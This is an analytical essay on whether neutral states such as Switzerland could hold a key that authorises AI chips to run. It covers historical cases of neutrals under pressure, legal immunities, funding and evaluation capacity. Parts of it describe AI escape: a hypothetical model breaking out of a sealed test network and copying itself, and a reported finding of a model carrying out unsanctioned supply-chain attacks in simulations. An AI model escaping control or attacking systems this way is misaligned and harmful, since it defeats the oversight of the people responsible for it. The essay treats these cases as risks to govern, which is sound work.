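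Swiss resistance to the Allies grew stronger in 1945 when the Allies disagreed among themselves, according to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, a US government report reproduced by PHDN. Dodis' *The Washington Agreement of 1946* (2016) explains that the Allies were by then also boycotting companies that had traded with the Axis. In May 1946 Switzerland agreed to pay 250 million francs in gold, sell German assets in the country and share the proceeds with the Allies.

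Switzerland then delayed the sales of German assets for years. By the end of 1948, according to PHDN, the United States had unblocked nearly 5 billion francs of private Swiss assets, and so had lost much of its leverage. In 1952 Switzerland settled the Allied claim to the German assets for about 121 million francs.

In the 1950s, Finland helped CoCom's members stop the resale of Western goods to the Soviet Union, but it refused to stop selling the Soviets its own tankers and copper. The Western powers didn't press Finland too hard because a weaker economy might have driven it closer to Moscow. Here too, the neutral state could refuse because the great powers were competing over it.

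Switzerland has also refused formal commitments while cooperating informally. The CIA's *Switzerland*, a declassified assessment of Swiss controls on technology exports, criticizes Bern for refusing to accept an American customs attaché. Bern also refused to consult US officials about particularly sensitive exports, because it considered this equivalent to joining CoCom.

Other refusals lasted because a rule left the neutral party little choice. Switzerland would not let other countries pass Swiss-made arms on to Ukraine, despite American criticism. It also turned down American military flights in March 2026, four months after the tariff deal that Washington could reverse. In 2014 SWIFT rejected calls to disconnect Russian and Israeli banks because no competent authority had ordered it to. In each case the powers applying pressure could manage without what they wanted, so these refusals are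 weaker evidence about a signature that would stop American and Chinese AI.

Neutrals also weakened their position by bargaining alone. Jensen-Eriksen notes that small CoCom members could block American proposals together, while each neutral had to deal with the United States by itself. Denmark, a member, kept a fairly independent trade policy, but Sweden, which stayed outside CoCom, made extensive concessions in practice. Neutrals that share a split key should promise in advance to negotiate only as a group.

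### How long neutrals resist

A neutral that wanted a pause when neither rival did would have to resist both for one to two years. The table shows roughly how long neutrals held out before giving way. The starting dates are approximate because pressure often builds gradually.

| Pressure | How the neutral gave way | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on Swiss assets, June 1941 | Agreed in March 1945 to curb trade with Germany | 195 weeks |
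| Talks on strategic exports, July 1951 | Oral Hotz–Linder understanding | 3 weeks |
| American summons for UBS customer data, July 2008 | Handed over the first names in February 2009 | 33 weeks |
| American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, May 2018 | SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in November | 26 weeks |
| American demands after the attack on Israel, October 2023 | Qatar held back Iran's money | Under 1 week |
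| 39% tariff on Swiss goods, August 2025 | Swiss concessions in November | 14 weeks |

Only the wartime refusal lasted as long as a pause would have to. Counting Qatar's case as one week, the six cases total 272 weeks of resistance and six surrenders, which gives a 2.2% chance of surrender each week. At that rate, a signer's probability of holding out for a year would be 0.978<sup>52</sup> ≈ 0.31. Without the wartime case, the weekly chance rises to 6.5% and the probability of holding out for a year falls to about 0.03.

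These figures are too pessimistic because the table includes only neutrals that gave way. Adding the roughly four years in which Switzerland refused to let its arms reach Ukraine would lower the weekly chance of giving way to a little over 1%. The estimate depends heavily on which cases are included, but refusing for two years looks difficult under any reasonable selection.

### When a neutral gives in

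A simple model helps to explain why some of these neutrals resisted and others did not. Let *C* be the cost that a great power threatens to impose, *r* the probability that it will carry out the threat, and *V* the value that the neutral places on its role, including its reputation. If giving in would cost the neutral its role, it gives in when

*rC* > *V*

Suppose a new tariff would cost Switzerland 3 billion francs a year and there is a 50% chance that Washington would impose it. Then *rC* is 1.5 billion francs a year, and Switzerland refuses only if being a signer is worth more than that. A fee like the one it charged for the mandate in Iran would make no difference. But 1.5 billion francs is only about 165 francs per person, and a country proud of its neutrality might well pay that.

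If the neutral can give in secretly, it loses its role only if someone finds out. Let *d* be the probability of discovery. The neutral now gives in when

*rC* > *dV*

With a 10% chance of discovery, Switzerland would refuse only if the role were worth more than 15 billion francs a year, or about 1,650 francs per person. A quiet exception is therefore the most dangerous demand for a signer that cares mainly about its reputation. Buterin's proof of publication would raise the chance of discovering secret signatures close to 100%, but it would not help if the signer kept quiet about chips that someone had already unlocked.

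The other great power can make discovery more costly. Suppose China would impose a penalty *P* on Switzerland for secretly helping the United States. Switzerland then gives in when

*rC* > *d*(*V* + *P*)

If *P* is 3 billion francs and discovery is certain, Switzerland refuses even if it places no value on its role, because 1.5 billion is less than 3 billion. If the chance of discovery is 10%, Switzerland refuses only if the role is worth more than 12 billion francs to it. China's threat therefore does little to deter Switzerland unless China is likely to find out.

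A signer has no such protection if it wants a halt when both rivals want to continue. Both can threaten it, and neither will punish it for signing. If each makes the same threat as before, the expected cost of refusing doubles to 3 billion francs a year. They can also raise their threats if the first ones fail, especially if they have read the signer's messages and know roughly what *V* is. Neutrals held out in 1941, in 1945 and in Finland's case because the great powers disagreed, but a neutral can't rely on such disagreement under the 3-of-3 rule, where its veto matters only if both rivals want to continue.

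## Legal protection, mandate and funding for a neutral signer

Law can block the more direct ways of controlling a signer, though it cannot stop a great power from threatening a tariff. Without legal protection, police with a warrant could seize the signing machine, a judge could order an official to sign, and a creditor could freeze the signer's bank account. States routinely protect international organizations from such actions, and Switzerland has a standard procedure for doing so.

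### What a host state can protect

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities* (2007), usually called the Host State Act, allows the Federal Council to make an organization's premises, property, archives and correspondence inviolable, which means Swiss officials may not enter, search or seize them. The Council can also exempt the organization from lawsuits, enforcement of judgments and taxes, and let it hold and move money freely.

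An organization qualifies only if it is non-profit, works in international relations and is of special interest to Switzerland. Ordinary non-governmental organizations get no immunity under the Act, so a panel of scientists registered as a Swiss association would have none. To get it, the panel would need recognition from states, for example in a treaty or a policy document that a group of states had adopted. The Act also covers independent commissions, but only those with a time limit. A small private body can still get some protection. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2022), a mediation group in Geneva, has published an agreement in which the Federal Council guarantees the Centre's independence and the inviolability of its archives.

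A fuller example is the ICRC's *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross* (1993) and the Swiss government. Its main protections are that:

- no Swiss official may enter the ICRC's buildings without its consent;
- its archives and data media are inviolable wherever they are;
- nobody may use Swiss courts to seize, expropriate or requisition its property;
- its staff are immune from legal process for their official acts, even after they leave;
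- its couriers and bags, which may carry data media, have the same status as diplomatic ones.

A signer with these terms could keep its machine in Geneva, protected from Swiss search warrants, and send an encrypted backup abroad by courier. Some gaps would matter more to a signer than to the ICRC. Swiss staff remain liable for military service, and only a limited number may keep working during a mobilization, so a small signing office could lose its operators. The ICRC must also offer a way to settle private disputes. A cloud company that lost money in a halt might call its loss a private dispute, so the signer's own agreement should rule out such claims.

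Under its agreement with the ICRC, Switzerland also bears no international responsibility for what the ICRC does on its territory. The same clause in an agreement with a neutral signer would give Switzerland a legal defense if another government blamed it for a halt in computing, but little political protection.

Switzerland and the ICRC amended their agreement for the first time in November 2020, to strengthen the protection of the ICRC's data, archives and communications. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland and ICRC adapt to the challenges of digitalisation* (2020), the new text can serve as a template for the ICRC's agreements with other countries.

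The ICRC needs agreements with other countries because its agreement with Switzerland binds only Switzerland. Debuf (2016), in *Tools to do the job*, counted 103 countries that had granted the ICRC immunities, 95 by agreement and eight through their own legislation. A new signer would start with none. A founding treaty that obliged every party to grant immunities, as the UN Charter does for the UN, would save the signer decades of bargaining.

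### The Simić decision

In 1999 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court in The Hague, had to decide whether the ICRC could withhold confidential information from an international court. Prosecutors in the case of Blagoje Simić and others wanted to call a former ICRC interpreter as a witness. He had accompanied ICRC staff on visits to places of detention, had contacted the prosecutors himself and was willing to testify (ICTY, 1999). The ICRC objected that governments would stop letting its delegates into prisons if they thought the delegates might later give evidence.

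In *The Prosecutor v. Simic et al* (1999), the ICTY refused to hear a witness testify about confidential ICRC information. Two of the three judges held that the states party to the Geneva Conventions had accepted a duty to keep such information out of court, because the ICRC could not do its work without confidentiality. They found that customary law also gave the ICRC a right to keep the information confidential, and saw no need to weigh that right against the interests of justice.

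The third judge, David Hunt, agreed that this witness should not testify but doubted that the right was absolute. He reasoned that states had promised the ICRC immunity in their own courts and had probably not been thinking of international criminal courts that did not yet exist. He would have let judges decide whether to require testimony in rare cases, such as one where only an ICRC employee could prove that the accused was innocent. The International Criminal Court (ICC) later wrote the ICRC's privilege into its rules. If the ICC considers ICRC evidence very important, it can consult the ICRC but cannot override a written objection.

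A signer would want this protection, but the ICRC probably could not extend its own to holding a compute key. The judges derived the right from the ICRC's humanitarian mandate and added that the organization could claim no interest in information an employee gained from tasks outside its competence. Signing authorizations for AI chips is currently outside that competence. A court could therefore question an ICRC official about a halt, while the same official's knowledge of prisons stayed protected. States would have to extend the privilege to signing, preferably in the treaty that created the task.

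### Keeping a key in another country

A signer with one office can lose its key to a fire or an invasion, so it needs a second site in another country, and that country must give the site legal protection. Estonia solved a similar problem in 2017 with a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg that holds copies of Estonian state records and can run the most important government services. Luxembourg provided "data center services along with immunity", one of its officials told Euronews (2019).

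Estonia and Luxembourg needed a special treaty for Estonia's data embassy because the rules on embassies were written for buildings staffed by diplomats. The preamble to the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2022) calls the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations "not sufficient" for hosting data. e-Estonia's *Data embassy* describes the data embassy as fully under Estonian control, with the same immunity as a physical embassy.

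Monaco followed with an agreement in July 2021. DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022) explains that the embassy's premises are exempt from search, requisition and attachment (seizure to secure a debt). Luxembourg's parliament did not approve the agreement until November 2022, so a signer should arrange a second site long before it needs one.

A Swiss signer could store a backup key in Austria on these terms. Luxembourg itself would be a poor choice because it belongs to NATO. The host still supplies the electricity and the network connection, and someone could cut either without entering the building. Legal immunity therefore protects better against theft of the key than against attempts to block a signature. To guard against blocking, the signer needs working machines in at least two countries.

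### What immunity leaves open

Immunity restricts only the police, courts and tax offices of the governments that grant it. It does not oblige anyone to trade with the signer. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the ICC's prosecutor and several of its judges. The court's full immunity in the Netherlands could not make banks and technology companies keep serving the sanctioned officials. No headquarters agreement obliges a manufacturer to supply the signer with chips for testing AI systems, or to repair its signing machine.

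The host can also withdraw its protection. Either Switzerland or the ICRC can end their agreement on two years' notice. Buterin's pause would last one to two years, so a signer with the same clause would stay protected through a full two-year pause even if the host gave notice on the first day.

A host government could act more quickly by revoking the signer's immunities. The Host State Act allows the Federal Council to do this when it finds that a beneficiary has abused them, and a government under pressure might call a refusal to sign an abuse. The ICRC could take that dispute to a three-member arbitration tribunal whose award binds both sides, but a signer could lose its machine long before the tribunal ruled. The signer's agreement with the host should state that withholding a signature is never an abuse and that the signer's immunities continue until the arbitrators decide.

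### Three legal forms

The signer could be an organ of a neutral government, an existing neutral organization that takes on signing as an extra task, or a new body headquartered in a neutral state. The table uses Switzerland and the ICRC as examples.

| | Organ of the Swiss government | ICRC with a new mandate | New body seated in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the key's holders | Federal Council or parliament | The ICRC's Assembly | Founding states, under a charter |
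| Who can dismiss them | The same authorities | The Assembly | Whoever the charter names |
| Whether parliament or a popular vote can bind it | Yes | Not directly, but Switzerland can end its immunities | Not directly, but Switzerland can end its immunities |
| Which courts can reach it | Swiss courts; foreign courts in commercial cases | Swiss courts in a few listed cases; foreign courts depending on local law | Those that the treaty and headquarters agreement allow |

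A government body would be the quickest to set up but the easiest to pressure, because the ministers under pressure from a tariff would also control the signature. A law could make the signer independent, like a central bank, but parliament could amend that law. Any group that collects 100,000 signatures can also force a vote on a constitutional amendment, which might forbid the signer from ever withholding its signature. That process takes years, so it is a greater threat to the signer's mandate than to any particular pause.

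The Swiss constitution generally bars the Federal Supreme Court from hearing challenges to acts of the Federal Council, so a refusal to sign would be harder to challenge in court if it came from the Council rather than an agency. Foreign courts normally give a state immunity, but American and Chinese law both make an exception for commercial activity. A Swiss signer should therefore charge no fee for signing, since a company could portray a paid authorization as a sale.

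Hardly anyone outside the ICRC could dismiss an ICRC signer, which is an advantage during a halt but a serious defect if the Assembly makes bad decisions. The signer's immunity is less secure. The 1993 agreement defines the ICRC's functions as those in the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross statutes, neither of which mentions compute keys. In the United States, the ICRC's protection rests on a 1945 statute that lets the president withdraw an organization's immunities by executive order.

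Founders of a new body could write the appointment, dismissal and immunity rules to fit the job. They could also probably avoid a Swiss referendum on the headquarters agreement, because the Host State Act authorizes the Federal Council to conclude such agreements itself. The Council approved the 2020 amendment to the ICRC's agreement nine days before the signing, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland and ICRC sign protocol amending headquarters agreement* (2020). If Switzerland joined the founding treaty, the risk of a referendum would normally return, so it might do better to host the body without joining. A new body's main handicap would be its lack of history. Hostile governments have trusted Switzerland and the ICRC for over a century, and a new institution in Geneva would gain only a little of that trust from its location.

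### A Swiss charter on European infrastructure

*The Trust Layer*, a 2026 essay that Gretzinger wrote in a personal capacity, is one published proposal for the third form. He thinks Europe cannot catch up with the leading AI developers and should instead supply the trust that their race destroys between parties that have reason to distrust each other. He proposes an institution that its members own jointly under a Swiss charter, which no member, bloc or host could amend alone. Its data centres would be in the EU, and access to the EU's 450 million consumers would give others a reason to accept its standards.

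Gretzinger separates the charter, the machines and the market so that nobody who controls one can take over the others. He chose Switzerland because it already hosts the ICRC, the BIS and CERN. Member central banks govern the BIS together, and countries share CERN, a physics laboratory, because none could afford it alone.

The institution's first job would be to run advanced AI models inside sealed sections of a processor. The data-centre operator could check that the seal is intact but could not copy the model. Customers would then know that no company or government could cut off their access on its own. The proposal mentions checking future agreements on AI capabilities only as a distant possibility.

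He acknowledges several weaknesses. Intel, AMD and Arm supply the firmware that attests to the sealed sections, and he expects open alternatives to take five to seven years. American export controls would probably make it impossible to run an institution that served both the United States and China from the start, so he would begin with democracies and admit others later. He concedes that this would make it allied infrastructure with a neutral charter. He also lists the EU's preference for infrastructure it controls, the damage that the 2022 sanctions did to Swiss neutrality, and a referendum that was still pending when he wrote. The referendum result has since removed that last obstacle.

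For a compute key, the phased opening is the most damaging concession, because a signer that China could not join at the start would not be neutral in the one contest that matters. Gretzinger also wants to prevent anyone from switching AI off alone, whereas Buterin's rule would let each signer do so. Gretzinger's precedents are weaker than he suggests. The BIS obeyed a coerced order to transfer Czechoslovak gold, and CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024. His separation of powers is still worth borrowing, because a signer with its charter, machines and money in different jurisdictions would be harder to capture than one with everything in Geneva.

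### The draft treaties of 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, published two draft agreements in 2025. Both would create new supervisory bodies controlled by the parties rather than rely on an existing neutral state or organization.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would set up an International Superintelligence Agency to monitor AI chips and enforce limits on training. Its Executive Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Executive Council would appoint a Director-General to a four-year term by a two-thirds majority and could recall them by the same majority. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

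The second draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives more weight to the two rivals. It makes the United States and China the only initial members of the governing council, on the grounds that no agreement can work without them and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Each country would also keep using its own intelligence services to check on the other.

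These drafts assume that Washington and Beijing already want a halt and need help verifying it. But a neutral signer is most useful when both governments want to continue, and a two-member council would do nothing in that case.

In the 15-member version, the Director-General can immediately change the limit on the size of training runs if waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days unless a majority of the Council extends it. A neutral signer could similarly be allowed to withhold its signature on its own for about four weeks, after which it would need the support of at least one rival government. It could still force both governments to consider a warning, but they would have much less to fear in giving it a key because it could no longer impose a two-year pause.

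### What the mandate has to settle

**War.** If the United States and China go to war, the least bad rule is that the signer's mandate continues unchanged. If war automatically stopped the chips, the side that was weaker in AI could gain from starting one, and if war automatically let them run without authorization, a government could escape a halt by declaring war. The treaty has to state expressly that it applies in wartime, as the Geneva Conventions do, because states often treat their agreements with an enemy as suspended.

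Every week the signer should publish in a public log the message it was asked to sign, the time, its decision and at least a short reason. Any dangerous technical details should go in a sealed annex for the other signers. The log should include refusals as well as signatures, because a missing signature has the same effect on a chip whether the signer refused or was unable to sign, for example because of a fire, and governments need to know at once which happened. The log could also list every contact from a government or company about that week's decision, which would make it riskier to pressure the signer privately.

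If a signer's staff are threatened, it would be safer for its authority to pass at once to a reserve holder in another country for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, than for the signer to stop signing. If it stopped signing under a 3-of-3 scheme, anyone who wanted a halt could stop the world's chips with a credible threat against the staff. Staff at the threatened site should be unable to sign during the transfer period even if they want to, because then nobody gains by threatening them.

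**Succession.** The reserve key in the chips and the checkable event that ends the signer's role, both suggested earlier, need a timetable. A neutral that plans to join an alliance could be required to give two years' notice, the same as a party ending the ICRC's headquarters agreement, and to help its successor meanwhile. The old holder's key and the successor's might both work for the last few months, after which the old holder would destroy its copies in front of witnesses from both rivals.

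**Removal.** In April 2002, after a campaign by the United States, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. The 48 votes were 87% of those cast but 49% of the members present, so counting abstentions as votes against dismissal would have kept him in office. MIRI's draft, which cites the same organization as a precedent, does not settle how to count abstentions.

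A signer also needs protection from the two rivals acting together. Suppose the United States and China each hold two of the nine votes on a removal panel, other states hold the remaining five, and dismissal takes seven. The rivals then need three of the other five votes, so their chances are the same as those of an attacker who must capture three of the five holders of a split key.

Requiring eight votes would make dismissal harder, but either rival could then block the removal of a signer it had captured on its own vote. If seven votes were required, it would need one ally to do so. The mandate should also list the permitted grounds for dismissal, such as bribery or loss of the key, and state that withholding a signature is not one of them. A government could still find a pretext, so the voting rule matters more than the list.

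### Paying for the signer

The ICRC's dependence on a few large donors shows the danger of yearly contributions. MIRI's draft would fund its agency through such contributions, with each state's share based on its share of UN contributions. On the current UN scale, the United States pays 22% and China 20%.

Suppose a signer costs 30 million francs a year and divides that among governments by their UN budget shares. If it withholds its signature and both rivals stop paying, it loses 12.6 million francs a year, so it would need a reserve of 25.2 million to cover a two-year pause. If the two rivals were the only contributors, it would need 60 million. Either sum is small, but the signer would have to ask the same governments to refill the reserve afterwards, and its staff would know this when deciding whether to sign.

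An endowment avoids the problem but costs much more. If investments earn 3% a year after inflation, paying 30 million francs a year indefinitely requires a fund of 1,000 million francs (30/0.03). If the United States froze half of it, the remaining 500 million would still cover the signer's costs for about 23 years.

A halt would probably cause stock markets to fall sharply, so owning shares would give the signer a conflict of interest. If 60% of the fund were in shares and they fell by 30%, the signer would lose 180 million francs, or six years of its budget, by refusing to sign. Gold and the bonds of small neutral states would remove most of this conflict, but they tend to earn less. At 1% a year, the endowment would have to be 3 billion francs to cover the budget.

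Governments that fund a signer in full at the start can't cut its budget later if it does its job badly. They are therefore likely to ask for easier removal in return, and the founders would have to resist that or lose much of the independence the endowment provides.

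## Whether neutral signers can have the technical expertise

A signer has to keep its key safe and know when to withhold its signature. Banks and internet companies keep keys safe every day, but hardly anyone has practised judging whether an AI system is dangerous enough to justify stopping the world's chips.

### Keeping the key safe

People in Switzerland already run shared keys professionally. Researchers at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, started drand, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers for lotteries and similar uses. According to EPFL, several independent organizations run it together so that none of them can rig the result. They sign jointly, as the holders of a split key would. Kudelski Security, a Swiss member of the group, explains in *drand and the League of Entropy is LIVE* (2019) that each organization can send its part of the signature without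 waiting for a leader.

The group behind drand now has 15 members. It accepts only organizations that have run critical infrastructure, and newcomers first prove themselves on a test network. A neutral signer could similarly sign practice messages for a year before any chip depended on it.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015), by researchers at Yale and EPFL, addresses a problem closer to the signer's. It presents CoSi, a system for bodies whose signatures many computers trust, such as a company that issues software updates. Independent witnesses countersign each statement before any computer accepts it, so a thief who steals the company's key cannot use it in secret. In tests, about 8,000 witnesses could sign in two seconds.

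Neutral signers would have the cryptographic expertise, although the Crypto AG affair shows why foreign engineers should inspect Swiss signing machines. According to Syta and colleagues, a witness can check that a date is roughly right or that a statement follows a published policy, and refuse to sign if either check fails. But it often cannot tell whether the statement is true, because only the body that made it has the facts. A compute signer would have the same trouble with an AI laboratory's statements.

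### Three rules for withholding

The rule that requires the least expertise from a signer is a list, published in the treaty, of events that require a halt. The signer would only check whether one had happened. An entry might read: "A developer reports that a copy of its model is running outside its control, and does not certify within 48 hours that it has shut the copy down." A few lawyers and security engineers could apply this rule. Writing the list is harder, because it requires foreseeing the danger.

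The signer could instead ask an outside panel of specialists. It would still need to know enough to choose the members and ask them a precise question. "Is there more than a 10% chance that a copy of this model is running outside the laboratory's control?" is a better question than "Is this model dangerous?", but someone has to choose the 10% threshold. That choice depends on how much harm a halt would do, and AI specialists have no special expertise in, for example, how a week without cloud computing would affect hospitals.

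Under the third rule, the signer relies on its own judgement and employs people who can test the model themselves.

| Rule | What the signer must know | What it needs access to | Whom an attacker would work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | How to confirm who sent a report and whether the event is on the list | Developers' reports | The developer, or the drafters of the list |
| Outside panel | How to choose specialists, frame a question and notice a careless answer | Enough evidence for the panel | The panel's members |
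| Own judgement | How advanced models behave and how to test them | Models, logs and a large computer | The signer's engineers |

### A warning four days before the signature

Suppose that on a Thursday an American laboratory tells the three signers that a model it was testing in a sealed network has found a way onto the internet. The laboratory has logs of the escape but calls them confidential, because they show how the model works and which weaknesses it exploited. The current authorization expires at midnight on Monday, and Washington and Beijing both intend to sign the next one.

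The behaviour is plausible for current models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software that they rely on.)

With the trigger quoted above, the signer's work is nearly done by Saturday. The signer signs if, within 48 hours, the laboratory says that no copy of the model got out or certifies that it has shut the copy down, and otherwise withholds its signature. A broader trigger, such as "a model makes an unauthorized connection to the internet", would stop the world's chips even if the model had only opened one web page. A narrower trigger might miss a model that left no copy behind but persuaded an outsider to run harmful code.

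The laboratory also decides what to report. If it knows that reporting a listed event will stop its own chips and those of all its customers, it will be tempted to describe the event as something else. The certificate reduces this temptation, because a laboratory that reports promptly and regains control loses nothing. But the signer still has only the laboratory's word that the copy is gone.

A panel could check the report for itself, though four days is tight. It might travel on Friday, read the logs on Saturday, question the engineers on Sunday and vote on Monday morning. This works only if the members already have security clearances and a secure place to meet. The US government may refuse to show an American company's logs to a Chinese member, and the Chinese government will trust the panel less without one.

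Adding specialists to a panel improves its accuracy less when they all rely on the same evidence. If seven specialists are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time. But all seven would be reading logs that the laboratory selected. If the selection misled all of them in one case out of five, the majority would be right about 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.87), which is no better than one specialist with sound evidence.

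A signer with its own engineers would want to repeat the test. The engineers might finish by Monday if they had worked with the model for weeks beforehand, but almost certainly not if they first saw it on Friday. Rushed or low-budget tests are also less reliable. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's finding that lower-budget tests can underestimate a model's abilities.

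Say the engineers think there is a 20% chance that the model can break out reliably. Their quick tests would catch such a model 60% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to

0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10.

Tests that catch 90% of dangerous models would bring it down to about 3%. Even then, the engineers would have learned only whether the model can escape. They would need logs and network records to determine whether a copy is at large.

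Under every rule, someone also has to judge what a halt would achieve. Withholding authorization stops the copy if it is running on rented chips that carry the lock, but on older chips without it the copy keeps running, while the people hunting for it lose some of their own computing power.

To handle checks that outlast the deadline, Syta and colleagues propose collecting two signatures from witnesses, one meaning "I have seen this" and the other "I have checked this". A witness that runs out of time gives only the first and raises an alarm later if the check fails. A late alarm is less useful against a model that may be copying itself, but a compute treaty could adapt the idea by letting any signer insist, once per warning, on an authorization that lasts three days instead of seven.

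The chips would then keep running until Thursday, and the laboratory would have to show its evidence to the panel by Wednesday. If it refused, the signer would withhold its signature. This combines a trigger that anyone can check with a panel that judges the evidence, and it gives the laboratory a reason to disclose. A neutral signer would need far less expertise for this than for testing models itself. However, the laboratory's government would be tempted to forbid the disclosure and dare the signer to withhold its signature.

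### What a neutral could check without seeing the secrets

Researchers who study how states could verify AI agreements have worked on the problem of confidential evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a scheme built around a neutral data centre, which both sides inspect and keep watching:

1. As the laboratory's computers work, they publish cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a piece of data. It reveals nothing about the data, but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
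2. The laboratory later sends the data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Machines there confirm that the data matches the commitments and run the other side's tests on it. Neither side sees the other's data or tests.
4. Both sides receive the results, and the data centre deletes everything else.

When software can't settle a question, human assessors could read agreed parts of the data inside the facility and send out only a yes or no for each judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest that even a flag visible from far outside the facility might be enough to signal the answer. Afterwards, the assessors might have to stay away from governments and AI companies for some years. In an extreme case, they might live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

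In the four-day scenario, the panel could ask whether the logs show the model sending a copy of itself to an outside machine, and learn only the answer. The commitments would show that nobody had edited the logs since Thursday, but only if the laboratory's computers had been publishing commitments before the incident.

The scheme is weakest against an escaped model, the case in this scenario where it is most needed. Harack and colleagues say that it cannot by itself verify computing that involves outside tools such as the internet, which an escaped model is by definition using. They think a few years of serious work could make rules about computing in data centres verifiable. For detecting and responding to AI emergencies, their answer is "no" today and "maybe" after five years of effort.

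Other researchers disagree about how soon any of this could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for building checks into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The board adds that confidential computing, a chip feature that hides data from a machine's operator, is probably not secure against everything a state could try. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

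Cruder measurements are available sooner but provide less information. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, in data centres whose operators were not trying to fool it. Suppose a neutral signer applied it to 1,000 computing jobs, ten of which broke the rules, and it was right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag about 59 jobs, of which only nine or ten would be violations. These flags would be useful for choosing where to send inspectors, but far too unreliable to justify stopping the world's chips.

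Inspectors can also interview people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think most technical approaches need years of research and that the science of testing models is at an early stage. They argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work for verifying many kinds of claims. In the scenario, the signer might learn more by questioning three of the laboratory's engineers separately on Friday than it could from any machine by Monday.

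In this research, a neutral state has a role other than holding a key. Harack and colleagues think a neutral state may be one of the best places for the data centre, partly because hosting it brings little or no diplomatic or military power. Each side could keep the right to wipe the machines. Harack and colleagues are more wary of licences that need every key holder's consent. Switzerland would provide trustworthy measurements, much as the six governments that offered to monitor nuclear tests in 1986 hoped to do, and that role is considerably easier to justify than holding a key.

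### Swiss capacity and the British evaluator

Switzerland can build a large language model from scratch, which few neutral countries can. EPFL and ETH Zurich released Apertus in 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), and published its training data and code. They trained it on CSCS's Alps supercomputer, which has roughly 10,750 Nvidia chips. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that over 10 million chip-hours went into the model and other specialized models, enough to occupy all of Alps for about 39 days.

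Apertus is well behind the models that a signer would worry about. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that version 1.5, released in July 2026, is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports one Swiss engineer's estimate that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared. The largest model still trails others of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, and a company that likes Apertus finds it weaker at multi-step tasks. A model would need those abilities to break out of a test environment, and the Swiss team has had little chance to study them in a model of its own.

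Swiss universities have some of the skills needed to test AI models, which differ from the skills needed to build them. Researchers at ETH Zurich created AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI system by planting instructions in text it reads. American government evaluators have since adapted it. Switzerland's foreign ministry also launched the International Computation and AI Network at Davos in January 2024, with ETH Zurich, EPFL and other partners, to give researchers in poorer countries access to computing. The network might help a Swiss signer gain diplomatic support, but it does not test dangerous models.

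Britain's AI Security Institute is an example of a full-scale government evaluator. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It gets leading models before their release and has tested more than 30 of them.

The £66 million is roughly 70 million francs, more than twice the 30 million a year used earlier as an example of a signer's whole budget. At a 3% return, funding it would take an extra endowment of about 2.3 billion francs. Switzerland could afford this, but access to the models would be harder to get. As Ansari notes, the British institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand them. Developers can cooperate with it fairly safely because it cannot switch off their chips, and they would have good reason to show less to an evaluator with that power. A signer that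 wanted to test models itself would therefore need the treaty to give it a right of access to both Chinese and American laboratories.

Even the British institute can't promise to catch every risk. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* points out that some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a system, and that testing tends to lag behind release. On 1 October 2026, the institute described recent changes to the security of its own test environment and the work that remained. A Swiss evaluator would have to secure its test environment too, since a dangerous model could escape from it.

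### American chips and former colleagues

A Swiss evaluator would depend on the industry it was judging. The Alps supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, and its successor probably will too. If those chips carried the weekly lock, a halt would stop the evaluator's own computer just when the evaluator needed to test whether restarting was safe. A restricted mode for small groups of chips would solve most of this problem, because many tests need far fewer chips than training does.

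Buying Chinese chips as well would make the evaluator less dependent on one supplier and let it run Chinese models on the hardware their developers use. But in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls, so a neutral evaluator would need US permission to buy chips from both countries.

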